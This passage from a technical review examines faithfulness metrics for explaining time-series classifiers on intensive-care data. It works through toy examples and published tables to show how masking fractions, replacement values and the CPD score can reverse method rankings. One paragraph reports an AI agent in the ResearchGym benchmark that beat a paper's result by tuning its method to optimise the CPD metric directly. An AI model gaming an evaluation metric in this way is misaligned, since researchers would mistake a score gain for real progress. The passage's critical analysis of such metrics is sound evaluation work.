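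This rule matters for methods such as Dynamask that score the whole grid. Other methods needed more extensive changes. WinIT, from *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions*, scores a feature by how the prediction changes when its values are missing over a window of time. It normally uses a second model to generate plausible substitute values, and that model requires a measurement at every step. Yeo and colleagues tried several adaptations and kept the one that worked best, which deletes the readings in the window and scores only the hours with a measurement. Their WinIT results apply to this version and may not carry over to the original.

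The 1,488-cell version of the mortality task has no empty cells because the researchers filled the gaps. The filled cells cause the same problem less visibly, because a mask has to cover 12 cells to remove a laboratory result carried forward for 12 hours. Age, gender, ethnicity and whether this was the first intensive-care admission never change during the stay, but they take up 4 × 48 = 192 cells, or 13% of the record. Replacing one of these cells with its feature's average over time leaves its value unchanged. In the test that uses this replacement, a mask that correctly marked age as important would waste up to 48 of its 298 cells.

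Scattered replacements can also have very little effect on the prediction, even when they cover a large share of the input. When Yeo and colleagues replaced a random half of the readings for their MIMIC-III mortality network, comprehensiveness was only 0.005. They replaced each reading with the patient's nearest remaining measurement of the same variable, which left the recorded course of the illness largely intact.

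### When the winner depends on the fraction

Even with the share fixed, the ranking of methods can depend on which share the researcher chose. Jang and colleagues tested masks on the mortality task at both 10% and 20%. At 10%, ExtrMask overturned 7.0% of the predictions and ContraLSP only 1.9%, fewer than Integrated Gradients with unsigned scores. At 20%, ContraLSP was marginally ahead, with 7.9% to ExtrMask's 6.8%.

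The 20% test used zeros, but the table with the 10% results doesn't name its replacement value. If the 10% test used averages, part of the change would come from that. The figure for unsigned Integrated Gradients makes this less likely. Enguehard found that replacing 20% of the cells with averages left 0.988 of the predictions unchanged, so replacing 10% with averages should have left at least about as many. The 10% test left 0.974, the same as the 20% test with zeros.

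The steady results for ExtrMask and Integrated Gradients suggest that the first 10% of cells had already overturned every prediction those rankings would overturn. ContraLSP's jump is harder to explain, but it would make sense if its masks gave the top score to well over 10% of the cells, because a cut at 10% would then take an arbitrary subset of the tied cells. In the cumulative test of only 50 cells, ContraLSP scored 0.013, against 0.204 for ExtrMask and 0.342 for unsigned Integrated Gradients. ContraLSP's low score fits a ranking with little order near the top, but it would equally fit a method that ranks the wrong cells first.

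Readers can follow the whole change in the tables in Yeo and colleagues. TI-SAE learns a dictionary of recurring patterns from the network's internal activity and scores readings by the patterns that drive the prediction. Each pattern covers a few variables over a stretch of time. Yeo and colleagues report a soft and a hard version of TI-SAE. TSR rescales gradient scores in two steps. Cluster-TCAV sorts the network's internal representations of readings into 50 clusters and gives every reading the importance of its cluster. The table shows comprehensiveness for predicting death on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital.

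| Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE (soft) | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.107 |
| TI-SAE (hard) | 0.079 | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.113 |
| TSR | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.114 |
| Cluster-TCAV | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.106 | 0.163 | 0.208 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

At 10% of the input, the soft version of TI-SAE scores three times as high as Cluster-TCAV. At 50% it scores about half as high as Cluster-TCAV and falls slightly behind TSR. Ties probably account for part of Cluster-TCAV's rise. It assigns at most 50 different scores across all of a patient's readings and sets the importance of some clusters to zero. A small cut may therefore take an arbitrary part of a cluster and leave similar readings behind, while a larger cut takes whole clusters.

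Such reversals were common. Yeo and colleagues tested the same type of network on three tasks (death, readmission within 30 days, and a stay longer than seven days) in each of the two databases. If we count the two versions of TI-SAE as one method, the method with the highest comprehensiveness at 10% also had the highest at 50% in only two of the six tests. Some margins were tiny, such as TI-SAE's lead over TSR of 0.013 to 0.012 at 10% for long stays in MIMIC-IV. Others were substantial at both 10% and 50%. For readmission in MIMIC-IV, Integrated Gradients led the soft version of TI-SAE by 0.050 to 0.039 at 10% but trailed it by 0.100 to 0.122 at 50%.

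Replacing more cells doesn't always move the prediction further, either. On the MIMIC-III mortality test, the comprehensiveness of the soft version of TI-SAE rose from 0.082 at 10% to 0.200 at 30%, then fell to 0.146 at 50%. On average, replacing the next fifth of the readings restored part of the network's confidence. The toy classifier's prediction also moves back when we replace the −3 cell after the +3 cell. TI-SAE's lead over Integrated Gradients was 0.099 at 30% and 0.036 at 50%, so the lead a researcher measures depends on the share tested.

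### Averaging over the removal order

To avoid relying on a single fraction, researchers can replace cells in order of importance, record the prediction along the way, and plot the result as a perturbation curve. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the predicted class's probability over the steps:

AOPC = (1/n) Σ_i C(f_i)

C(f_i) is the comprehensiveness at the fraction f_i, and n is the number of fractions. Samek and colleagues used a score of this kind when they averaged over 100 patches of a photograph. Yeo and colleagues use AOPC for their main comparison, in which TI-SAE has the highest average on four of five networks.

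The average depends on which fractions go into it. On the MIMIC-IV mortality test, Yeo and colleagues report an AOPC of 0.102 for the soft version of TI-SAE and 0.099 for Cluster-TCAV. Plain averages of the five columns in the table above would be 0.106 and 0.111, putting Cluster-TCAV ahead, so their calculation apparently gives more weight to small fractions. If we weight the five columns 5:4:3:2:1, so that early removals count most, the gap becomes wide.

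| Weighting of the fractions | TI-SAE (soft) | Cluster-TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| All five equal | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| AOPC as published | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| 5:4:3:2:1 | 0.104 | 0.079 |

The published difference of 0.003 is too small to support a ranking, because TI-SAE's AOPC varied with a standard deviation of 0.008 when Yeo and colleagues retrained one part of it five times on the MIMIC-III test. But the two methods are far from equivalent, and their nearly equal averages hide the most useful fact about them, which is that one finds influential readings early and the other finds them late.

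AOPC checks only one end of the ranking. A mask could put the right cells first and order the rest badly, and the early part of the curve would not show it. The degradation score (DS) uses a second curve, which the researcher gets by replacing the least important cells first. With a good mask this curve should stay high for a long time while the other drops quickly. DS is the average gap between them:

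DS = average over f of [p_least(f) − p_most(f)]

Here p_least(f) is the probability of the predicted class after replacing the least important share f, and p_most(f) is the same probability after replacing the most important share f.

DS is closely related to the scores in the previous section. Replacing the least important 80% of the cells is the same as keeping only the top 20%, which is the sufficiency test at 20%. If both curves run from 0% to 100% in equal steps, every sufficiency test therefore appears once in the first curve and every comprehensiveness test once in the second. The original probability cancels, which leaves

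DS = average comprehensiveness − average sufficiency

DS therefore has the same weakness as signed sufficiency. A mask scores better on DS when its top cells alone make the network more confident than the full record did.

DS has one advantage over AOPC, which is that a random mask has an expected score of zero. The reverse of a random ranking is also a random ranking, so the two curves coincide on average. The AOPC of a random mask is usually above zero, by an amount that depends on the network and the replacement. When Yeo and colleagues replaced readings with the typical value for each variable, random masks had an average AOPC of 0.014 on two of their networks and 0.025 on another. Comparing AOPC scores across networks requires subtracting these baselines first.

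With equal weights, half of the steps in DS involve records that have lost more than half of their cells. A decaying weight shifts the score towards the early removals, as in the table above, but the researcher has to choose the decay rate, and that choice can change the winner. Publishing the full curves avoids the choice and lets readers look at the fraction that matters to them. For a doctor who checks a patient's ten top-ranked readings out of 1,488 cells, that fraction is 0.7%, while the smallest in Yeo and colleagues' tables is 10%.

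## Opposite effects that cancel, and cumulative scores

Comprehensiveness, accuracy and CE are computed after replacing a whole set of cells at once, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. In the toy classifier, the cells contribute +3, −3, +1 and +1. A correct mask ranks the +3 and −3 cells first, but replacing both leaves the probability at 0.881, so its comprehensiveness is zero. A poor mask that ranks the two +1 cells first gets a higher comprehensiveness of 0.381, because replacing them lowers the probability to 0.5.

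A perturbation curve gives some protection against this cancellation if it has a point after every cell. If the +3 cell is replaced first, the correct mask has falls of 0.612 and 0, which average 0.306, while the poor mask has falls of 0.150 and 0.381, which average 0.265. But if the curve is drawn in steps of 10%, each step replaces about 154 cells of a hospital record, and the curve doesn't show effects that cancel within a step.

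### One set of attributions, ranked two ways

Jang and colleagues showed how much this can matter on the mortality task. They ranked the signed scores from Integrated Gradients in two ways. The unsigned ranking uses absolute values, so cells with strong scores come first whether they support or oppose the prediction. The signed ranking starts with the most positive score, so cells that oppose the prediction come last. They then replaced the top 10% of cells in each ranking, about 154 of 1,536.

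| Method | Predictions kept at 10% (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed ranking | 0.855 |
| ExtrMask | 0.930 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned ranking | 0.974 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 |

TimeX++ trains a separate network to produce its masks. The signed ranking raised the share of predictions that Integrated Gradients overturned from 2.6% to 14.5%, twice that of the best rival, although the attributions themselves were the same. If the classifier predicts death for only about 2.5% of patients, as the earlier figures suggested, the signed ranking must also have overturned many predictions of survival.

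Jang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy test is flawed because anyone could top the table by setting an old method's negative scores to zero. This seems right as a complaint about fairness, since a method that reports only the size of an effect cannot rank the supporting cells first.

Cancellation may not explain the whole gap. Accuracy changes only when the predicted class changes, and replacing a cell that opposes the prediction can't help to overturn it. Each opposing cell in the top 10% also takes the place of a supporting cell, so the unsigned ranking would produce fewer flips even if no effects cancelled. Replacing only the supporting cells in the unsigned top 10% would separate the two explanations. If flips rose to nearly 14.5%, cancellation would be the main cause, but if they stayed near 2.6%, the main cause would be the places taken by opposing cells.

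People also often have good reason to want a signed ranking. A doctor who asks why the network predicts death probably wants the readings that point towards death, and Jang and colleagues say that users typically want the positively contributing features. A test that favours supporting cells suits that purpose, but it is misleading when used to judge an unsigned mask, which is meant to show the cells that matter in either direction.

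### Adding up the steps

Jang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the cells one at a time and add up the size of every change along the way. They call the total the cumulative prediction difference (CPD):

CPD = Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁, summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

Here x_k is the series after replacing the k cells with the largest absolute scores, F gives the class probabilities, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. Higher values of this metric are better. With two classes, the probabilities change by equal and opposite amounts, so the sum is twice the absolute change in the predicted class's probability.

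Its counterpart, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), uses the same formula but starts with the cells that have the smallest absolute scores. A lower CPP is better, because replacing cells marked as unimportant should not change the prediction.

In the toy classifier, replacing the +3 cell lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.269, and then replacing the −3 cell raises it back to 0.881. CPD adds the sizes of these two changes, 0.612 each, so they total 1.224 instead of cancelling. Replacing the two +1 cells lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.731 and then to 0.5, for a total of 0.381. Summed over both classes, the totals are 2.447 and 0.762. CPD therefore scores the correct mask, which selects the +3 and −3 cells, well above the mask that selects the two +1 cells.

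But that result depends on which of the two strong cells is perturbed first, and a correct unsigned mask doesn't determine the order because both cells have the same absolute score. If the −3 cell is perturbed first, the probability rises from 0.881 to 0.993 and then falls back to 0.881, and the total is only 0.225.

| Order of replacement | Successive probabilities | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
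| +3, then −3 | 0.881, 0.269, 0.881 | 1.224 |
| −3, then +3 | 0.881, 0.993, 0.881 | 0.225 |
| +1, then +1 | 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 | 0.381 |

If the tie is broken the other way, the poor mask again gets the better score. Replacing the −3 cell first pushes the prediction up to the flat part of the logistic curve, where the probability hardly changes, and replacing the +3 cell then only brings it back down. CPD stops opposite effects from cancelling in the total, but it still measures each effect as a change in probability, which depends on the classifier's confidence after the earlier replacements.

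### What changes on the intensive-care task

The methods rank very differently under CPD on the mortality task. TIMING, which Jang and colleagues introduced along with CPD, ranks first. It modifies Integrated Gradients by holding randomly chosen stretches of the record at their real values while scaling the rest up from zero, so that the network's inputs are closer to real patient records. The table compares CPD with the accuracy test, with Integrated Gradients ranked by absolute value.

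| Method | Kept at 10% | Kept at 20% | CPD, K = 50 | CPD, K = 100 | CPD at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.366 | 0.505 | 0.597 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.342 | 0.469 | 0.549 |
| ExtrMask | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.027 | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.921 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.051 |

ContraLSP overturns the most predictions at 20% but ranks last of the fourteen methods on CPD, at both K = 50 and K = 100. When K doubles, TimeX, the predecessor of TimeX++, overtakes LIME for seventh place, and every other method keeps its rank.

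A good ranking should place the most influential cells early, so the second 50 cells should add less than the first 50. For Integrated Gradients, the first 50 add 0.342 and the second 50 add 0.127. For ContraLSP, the first 50 add 0.013 and the second 50 add 0.015, which fits the earlier suspicion that its ranking has little order near the top.

The new way of counting is not the only possible cause of the reversal, because the share of replaced cells also fell, from 20% to 3.3% at K = 50 and 6.5% at K = 100. For ContraLSP, the smaller share seems to explain most of the reversal. ContraLSP was already behind Integrated Gradients on accuracy at 10%, so its lead comes from cells further down the ranking, which a test of 50 or 100 cells doesn't reach.

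The two scores rank ExtrMask and unsigned Integrated Gradients differently even at the same fraction. At 10%, ExtrMask overturns more than twice as many predictions, but its CPD is little more than half as large. Integrated Gradients has the higher CPD at 10% whether cells are replaced with averages or zeros. Jang and colleagues explain this by saying that ExtrMask and similar methods give almost no importance to cells that oppose the prediction. As evidence, they report CPP results in which cells that these methods rank as unimportant still move the prediction considerably.

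The gap between the two may be smaller at 20%. ExtrMask's comprehensiveness there was 0.234, a shift of at least 0.467 summed over both classes. CPD can't be smaller than that shift, as the next part explains, so ExtrMask's CPD must rise from 0.305 at 10% to at least 0.467 at 20%. The CPD of Integrated Gradients at 20% could be 0.549 or higher.

TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients is much less secure than the lead of both over the masks. At K = 50, TIMING leads by 0.024, and each score has a standard error of 0.021. The difference could be steadier than those errors suggest, because both methods explain the same patients. But changing TIMING's settings can shift its score by about as much as the lead. Jang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of the number and length of the retained stretches, and CPD ranged from 0.345 to 0.366. Their default scored highest, and the lowest score barely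 beats the 0.342 of Integrated Gradients. If they chose the default using the same patients, part of the lead comes from picking the best of twelve.

Results on the other datasets are mixed on this point. At 10%, with zeros as the replacement, TIMING scores higher than Integrated Gradients on all six real datasets that Jang and colleagues tested. On sensor data from simulated boilers it scores 1.578 against 0.752, a gap too large to be explained by a choice among similar settings. On the power use of household freezers it scores 0.409 against 0.405, a gap much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.11.

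### Movement that goes back and forth

CPD measures the length of the path that the prediction takes, while the older scores measure the distance between its two ends. By the triangle inequality, a path can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends:

CPD ≥ ‖F(x₀) − F(x_K)‖₁

With two classes, the two sides are equal only if the prediction never reverses direction. A low CPD is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. ContraLSP's CPD of 0.013 means that replacing its top 50 cells together changed the predicted class's probability by at most 0.0065 on average. Those cells had almost no effect on the network's output, separately or together, at least when replaced with zeros.

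A high CPD can come from large effects in one direction, from large opposing effects, or from a removal order that makes the prediction go back and forth. Suppose the four cells contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2 to the log-odds, which therefore start at 0, a probability of 0.5. All four cells are equally important, so any order is a correct ranking.

| Order of replacement | Successive probabilities | Total movement |
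|---|---|---|
| +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0.5, 0.119, 0.5, 0.119, 0.5 | 1.523 |
| +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0.5, 0.119, 0.018, 0.119, 0.5 | 0.964 |

The alternating order scores 58% more than the grouped order for the same four cells. It keeps returning the prediction to the steep middle of the logistic curve, where the next removal has a large effect, while the grouped order first moves the prediction to the flat end.

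Jang and colleagues themselves warn that alternating positive and negative cells can inflate the score, and say that signed methods should not use the signs to arrange the order. This is a reasonable rule against cheating, but a ranking by absolute value will often alternate unintentionally when supporting and opposing cells have similar magnitudes. Methods that mark only supporting cells never have their scores inflated this way. One could estimate how much the order contributes to a score by repeatedly shuffling cells of nearly equal magnitude and reporting the spread of the resulting scores.

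The reversal must be large in one experiment, where Jang and colleagues repeated the mortality test on a convolutional network. TIMING had a CPD of 1.826 at K = 100 and kept 87.4% of the predictions at 20%. When a prediction is kept, the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5 both before and after, so that probability can change by at most 0.5, compared with at most 1 when the prediction flips. The average change at 20% is therefore at most 0.874 × 0.5 + 0.126 × 1 = 0.563, or 1.126 over both classes. CPD never falls as K grows, so it must be at least 1.826 at 20%. At least 0.70 of it, more than a third of the score at K = 100, therefore doesn't appear in the final shift.

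If a patient's record contains strong evidence on both sides, a faithful ranking should move the prediction back and forth, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But CPD alone doesn't distinguish such movement from an accident of ordering. Reporting the one-shot shift next to CPD would at least show how much of the movement remained after opposite changes cancelled.

Small fluctuations could also add up over many steps. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.342 over 50 removals corresponds to an average change of 0.0034 per removal in the predicted class's probability. A random ranking would show how much change to expect from replacing any 50 cells, but Jang and colleagues' table does not include one. However, the lowest scores in the table are around 0.015, so this background change is probably small on that network.

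CPD also does not measure whether the signs are right. Multiplying every score in a signed mask by −1 presents all the evidence for death as evidence for survival, but leaves the mask's absolute values, ranking and CPD unchanged. Jang and colleagues criticise earlier work for neglecting the direction of effects. Their score gives methods credit for finding opposing cells, but not for identifying which of the cells they find are the opposing ones.

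### CPD beyond its first paper

The metric and the method that scores best on it come from the same paper, so independent replication matters. The most extensive later use of the metric is in *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun et al., 2025; published at ICLR 2026). Its six authors include all three who wrote TIMING, so it isn't independent. However, it uses a different task, network and replacement value, and it is more critical of CPD than one might expect.

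Kim and colleagues explain why a prediction changed between two moments, such as a rise in a patient's risk over the last hour. They adapted fourteen existing methods and added their own, SWING, which adds up gradients along a path through the patient's earlier records. On intensive-care data, they removed 50 cells, filled each with the last earlier value, and measured how much this altered the predicted change in risk. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000.

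| Method | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 |
| TimeX | 16.99 | 50.34 |
| ExtrMask | 16.66 | 29.91 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 |

Kim and colleagues write that gradient methods often beat the recent masks here too, as they did in 2025. That is true for some masks, but WinIT and ExtrMask beat both TIMING and Integrated Gradients on both scores. WinIT had ranked eleventh of fourteen in the earlier CPD test. Too much changed between the two experiments to tell which difference was responsible, but the advantage of gradient methods under CPD clearly doesn't hold for time series in general. Kim and colleagues again developed the newest method themselves.

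They also name three weaknesses of CPD and CPP. The scores neglect the relative ranking of the top cells, treat each moment separately although attributions evolve over time, and ignore the sizes of the attributions, using only their ranking. The toy classifier shows the first weakness. Replacing the +3 cell and then a +1 cell moves the probability by 0.762 in total, and so does the reverse order, although only the first order is correct.

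To fix this they average CPD over all the prefixes of the ranking, which gives the area under prediction difference (AUPD):

AUPD = (1/2K) Σ [CPD(k) + CPD(k − 1)], summed over k = 1, …, K

Measured on the predicted class's probability, the correct order now scores 0.496 and the reverse order 0.265. But AUPD doesn't remove the advantage of alternating positive and negative effects. For the cells +2, +2, −2 and −2, the alternating order scores 0.762 and the grouped order 0.482, the same 58% advantage.

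For the third weakness, they correlate a method's scores with the shifts it causes, cell by cell. SWING reaches 0.40, and no established method exceeds 0.28. ExtrMask, which did well on CPD, reaches only 0.08, so the sizes of its scores are only weakly correlated with the sizes of the effects.

Outside this group, *ResearchGym* (2026) used CPD as a target for AI agents. In this benchmark, an agent works on the problem of a published AI paper without seeing the paper's solution. An agent beat the original only on TIMING's task. In the winning run, the agent graded its work 13 times over 9.5 hours and used the CPD scores to guide each revision. The agent's method looks for cells that favour the predicted class over the alternatives and sets all negative scores to zero, a step that, according to *ResearchGym*, "directly optimizes for the CPD metric".

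Discarding the opposing cells can raise a score designed to give credit for them, as the toy classifier shows. If the mask sets the −3 cell to zero, its top two cells are +3 and a +1, and the total movement is 0.762. The correct unsigned mask gets 1.224 or 0.225 depending on how the tie is broken, an average of 0.724. When a prediction is already confident, removing an opposing cell moves it very little, so ranking a supporting cell in its place often raises the score. The effect can go the other way on real data: on the mortality task, ranking Integrated Gradients by signed value lowered CPD from 0.342 to 0.248.

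In *What Places an Action Boundary?*, Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026) independently tested TIMING, without using CPD, on two networks that find actions in videos and estimate when each action starts and ends. In explaining the networks' confidence in the type of action, TIMING did worse than Integrated Gradients on every measure, with both networks and both video collections. Lan and colleagues attribute part of this to TIMING's default settings, which leave many steps of short videos without a score.

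For the start and end times, TIMING beat Integrated Gradients when the test removed pieces from an intact video, but mostly lost when the test restored pieces to an overwritten one. Lan and colleagues point out that TIMING computes its scores with most of the video left in place, which resembles the removal test. CPD at K = 50 also starts from an intact record and replaces only 3.3% of it, so it may favor TIMING for the same reason.

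### Predicting the cancellation

A test can also let opposite effects cancel and check whether the mask predicts this. One of Lan and colleagues' measures, an extension of an older score called Sensitivity-n, removes many different groups of neighbouring steps, adds up the signed scores in each group, and computes the correlation between these sums and the measured changes in the output. If a mask gives two cells scores of +3 and −3, it predicts no change when both are removed, so an unchanged output counts in the mask's favour.

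The toy classifier has six pairs of cells. For each pair, the table compares the fall in probability with the sum of the correct scores.

| Pair replaced | Fall in probability | Sum of signed scores | Sum of unsigned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| +3 and a +1 (two pairs) | 0.762 | 4 | 4 |
| −3 and a +1 (two pairs) | −0.101 | −2 | 4 |
| +1 and +1 | 0.381 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation over the six pairs is 0.98 for the signed mask and −0.29 for the unsigned one. The score does not use a removal order, so neither ties nor alternation can change it, and a mask with all its signs reversed would score −0.98. The test works only for signed masks. Dynamask and ExtrMask report only sizes, and even a perfect unsigned mask would fail whenever supporting and opposing cells fall in the same group.

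## What replaces the removed values

All of these scores depend on the value that the researcher writes into a removed cell. Their first premise is that this replacement removes the cell's information and does nothing else. However, the replacement can also create an input unlike anything in the training data. Separately, even a natural-looking replacement can fail to remove the information, because the network may be able to recover the old value from the new one or from the rest of the record.

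### The common choices

In the table, x_t is the value of one feature at time t, and W is the number of time steps on each side of a window.

| Replacement | Value written at time t | What it destroys | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the value | nothing, unless the value was already near zero |
| Time average | the feature's mean over the whole series | rises and falls | the feature's overall level |
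| Local average | the mean from t − W to t + W | changes faster than the window | slower trends and part of the cell itself |
| Blur | a weighted mean, with weight exp(−d²/2σ²) at distance d | fine detail | trends and part of the cell itself |
| Noise | a random draw, usually with mean 0 and variance 1 | the value | nothing of the value |
| Sign flip | −x_t | the direction of the value | its size and timing |
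| Interpolation | a point on the straight line between the two ends of the gap | the shape inside the gap | both ends and any straight trend |
| Learned value | the output of a network that reads the series | depends on its training | whatever it copies or can predict from the rest |

Another option is augmented feature occlusion, a variant of Feature Occlusion that replaces the removed values with values from randomly chosen training series.

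The effect of a replacement also depends on the shape of the signal. The next table gives each rule's replacement for the fourth value of a ramp (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and of a spike (0, 0, 0, 6, 0).

| Replacement | Ramp (original value 4) | Spike (original value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Time average | 3 | 1.2 |
| Local average, W = 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Blur, σ = 1 | 3.87 | 2.54 |
| Interpolation | 4 | 0 |
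| Sign flip | −4 | −6 |

Interpolation removes the entire spike but leaves the ramp intact. The local average and the blur leave at least a third of the spike's height, because both calculations include the cell being replaced.

The meaning of zero depends on how the researcher scaled the data. A heart rate of zero in raw units means the heart has stopped. But Enguehard normalised every measure in the hospital records, so on this task the "zero" replacement inserts the average over all patients, while the "average" replacement inserts the patient's own average.

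### Cells that already hold the replacement value

Replacing a cell with the value it already has changes nothing, so the cell counts as unimportant under every score. Suppose a network computes the log-odds of survival as 3 − 2x, where x is normalised lactate. The probability of survival is 0.953 for a patient with average lactate (x = 0) and 0.047 for a patient with x = 3. The network relies on lactate in both cases. Replacing lactate with zero changes the second prediction from death to survival but leaves the first unchanged, so correctly marking the average reading as the reason for predicting survival does not improve the mask's score.

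Integrated Gradients has the same problem when its path starts from zero. Its score for a cell is the cell's value multiplied by an average gradient, so a cell that holds zero always scores zero. If Integrated Gradients and a zero-replacement test both rate such a cell as unimportant, their agreement is no evidence about whether the network used it.

This matters a good deal in hospital records, where researchers fill in many of the values. Enguehard carried the last measurement forward and used a standard value when there was no earlier one. A laboratory test that nobody ordered therefore becomes 48 identical cells, and replacing them with their average over time changes none of them. Zeros don't change them either if the standard value is the average over all patients. Jang and colleagues filled every missing entry with one constant, which causes the same problem if that constant equals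 the replacement value. The network could still be using these cells, because doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, which makes the absence of a test informative.

The time average can also hide features that do vary. Suppose a patient's lactate is 1 for the first 24 hours and 3 for the next 24, so the average is 2. Replacing the second day with 2 removes only half of the rise. If the network uses only the average lactate over the stay, replacing all 48 hours with that average doesn't change the prediction, even though the mask has marked exactly the cells the network used.

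### Smooth signals that the neighbours rebuild

Interpolation works well on an isolated spike, but it can restore part of a wider pulse. In the series 0, 0, 3, 6, 3, 0, 0, removing the first 3 changes nothing, because the line between its neighbours, 0 and 6, passes through 3. Removing only the peak replaces the 6 with a 3 and leaves a lower pulse. We have to remove all three raised values together to get a flat line. A test that replaces values one at a time would give the two sides of the pulse no importance, even for a network that responds to the whole shape.

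A local average can leave the pulse recognisable even after we replace the entire series. Dynamask's version, as Enguehard describes it, averages the original values, including those of other cells that the mask removes. With W = 1, replacing all seven cells gives 0, 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, 0. A wider window would flatten the pulse further, but Enguehard points out that it isn't clear how to choose the width or how the window would deal with patterns that repeat over long periods.

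Replacing values with a local average, or with a line between the readings on either side, does not remove a steady level. If a patient's temperature is high for two days, both replacements are also high. They can test whether the network relies on a feature's short-term shape, but they are poor tests of whether it relies on the feature's level.

### Information that the record holds twice

Replacing a cell can erase its value completely and still not change the output, because other cells hold the same information. Suppose a network computes the log-odds of death as twice the patient's highest lactate reading minus 5. The patient had one reading of 4, which the researcher carried forward for 12 hours, and every other hour holds a 1. Replacing a single 4 with a 1 leaves the highest reading at 4 and the log-odds at 3.

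| Copies of the 4 replaced with zero | Highest value left | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.953 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.953 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.047 |

A mask that marks 11 of the 12 copies scores the same as one that marks none. Adding up the change in prediction at each step, as CPD does, doesn't help, because the first 11 changes are all zero. If the network averaged lactate over time instead, each replacement would change the prediction a little, and a mask that marks 11 copies would get most of the score of one that marks all 12.

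It is debatable whether the network "used" each of the 12 cells. None was necessary, since the network would have made the same prediction if any one were removed. But the reading as a whole decided the prediction, and a doctor would want the mask to show it. So if removing cells leaves the prediction unchanged, this shows only that the network could do without them given everything that remained, not that it ignored them.

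Enguehard uses repetition to argue for the opposite conclusion. His example is a series with regular spikes and a larger one at the end. He thinks the third spike very likely doesn't matter, because it is just part of a regular pattern. A blur or an average flattens that spike, which changes the input a great deal and could lead an explanation method to rate the spike as important. A learned replacement should put another spike in its place, so the prediction would hardly change and the method would correctly rate the spike as unimportant.

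This is an illustration rather than an experiment, and the right answer depends on the network. If the network responds only to the large final spike, Enguehard is right, although a blur would also leave the prediction unchanged. If the network detects missing beats, flattening the third spike changes the prediction because the network responds to its absence. A learned replacement that restores the spike would hide this response. Both tests are reasonable, but the learned replacement tests whether the spike adds information that the network couldn't infer from the rest of the series, while the blur tests whether removing the spike changes the prediction.

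Liu and colleagues raise the related objection that blurred and learned replacements can stay so close to the original values that they still contain evidence for the predicted class. Enguehard tried to prevent this with a penalty that pulls the learned values towards zero. When he reduced the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.1 on the synthetic two-state data, the share of relevant cells that the mask found, averaged over thresholds, fell from 0.75 to 0.08. With a weak penalty, little stops the replacement network from reproducing the original values, so the mask can discard relevant cells without affecting the prediction.

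### Averages and zeros on the intensive-care task

Enguehard tested nine methods on the mortality task with both kinds of replacement, replacing 20% of the cells each time. The table adds the CE values from Jang and colleagues, who also replaced 20% with zeros. GradientSHAP is related to Integrated Gradients and uses random starting points, and RETAIN is a network whose built-in attention weights serve as importance scores.

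| Method | Kept, averages | Kept, zeros | CE, averages | CE, zeros | CE, zeros (Jang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtrMask | 0.981 | 0.943 | 0.118 | 0.318 | 0.485 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.095 | 0.128 | 0.136 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.098 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.097 | 0.125 | 0.374 |
| Feature Occlusion | 0.988 | 0.971 | 0.095 | 0.122 | 0.101 |
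| Augmented occlusion | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.098 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Dynamask | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.097 | 0.106 | 0.131 |
| LIME | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.094 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| RETAIN | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.093 | 0.0123 | – |

RETAIN's 0.0123 is probably a misprint for 0.123. A patient whose prediction flips adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the total CE. If 2.9% of the predictions flipped, those patients alone would bring the average to at least 0.020, which is already higher than 0.0123.

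ExtrMask ranks first on these two measures, and on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, whether the removed values are replaced with averages or zeros. Its lead is much larger with zeros. Its comprehensiveness is 0.015 with averages and 0.109 with zeros, while no other method exceeds 0.001 with either.

The order of the other methods changes. GradientSHAP moves from near the bottom on CE to second place, and Dynamask falls from the middle to near the bottom. But these eight methods score almost the same when averages replace the removed values, so their original order meant little. Enguehard also varied the masked fraction from 10% to 60% with both replacements and plotted the curves for some of the methods. He concludes that ExtrMask beats the others with either replacement.

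Enguehard suggests why a patient's own average has so little effect, which is that many of the measures barely change during the stay. He offers this to explain a surprising result from a simpler version of ExtrMask, which fits its mask with plain zeros instead of learned values. (The headings for CE and comprehensiveness in his table for the zero test appear to be swapped, and the figures below assume so.)

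| Values used while fitting the mask | CE, tested with averages | CE, tested with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask's fixed replacement | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Zeros | 0.116 | 0.305 |
| Learned, reading the series in both directions | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| Learned, reading only forwards | 0.122 | 0.344 |

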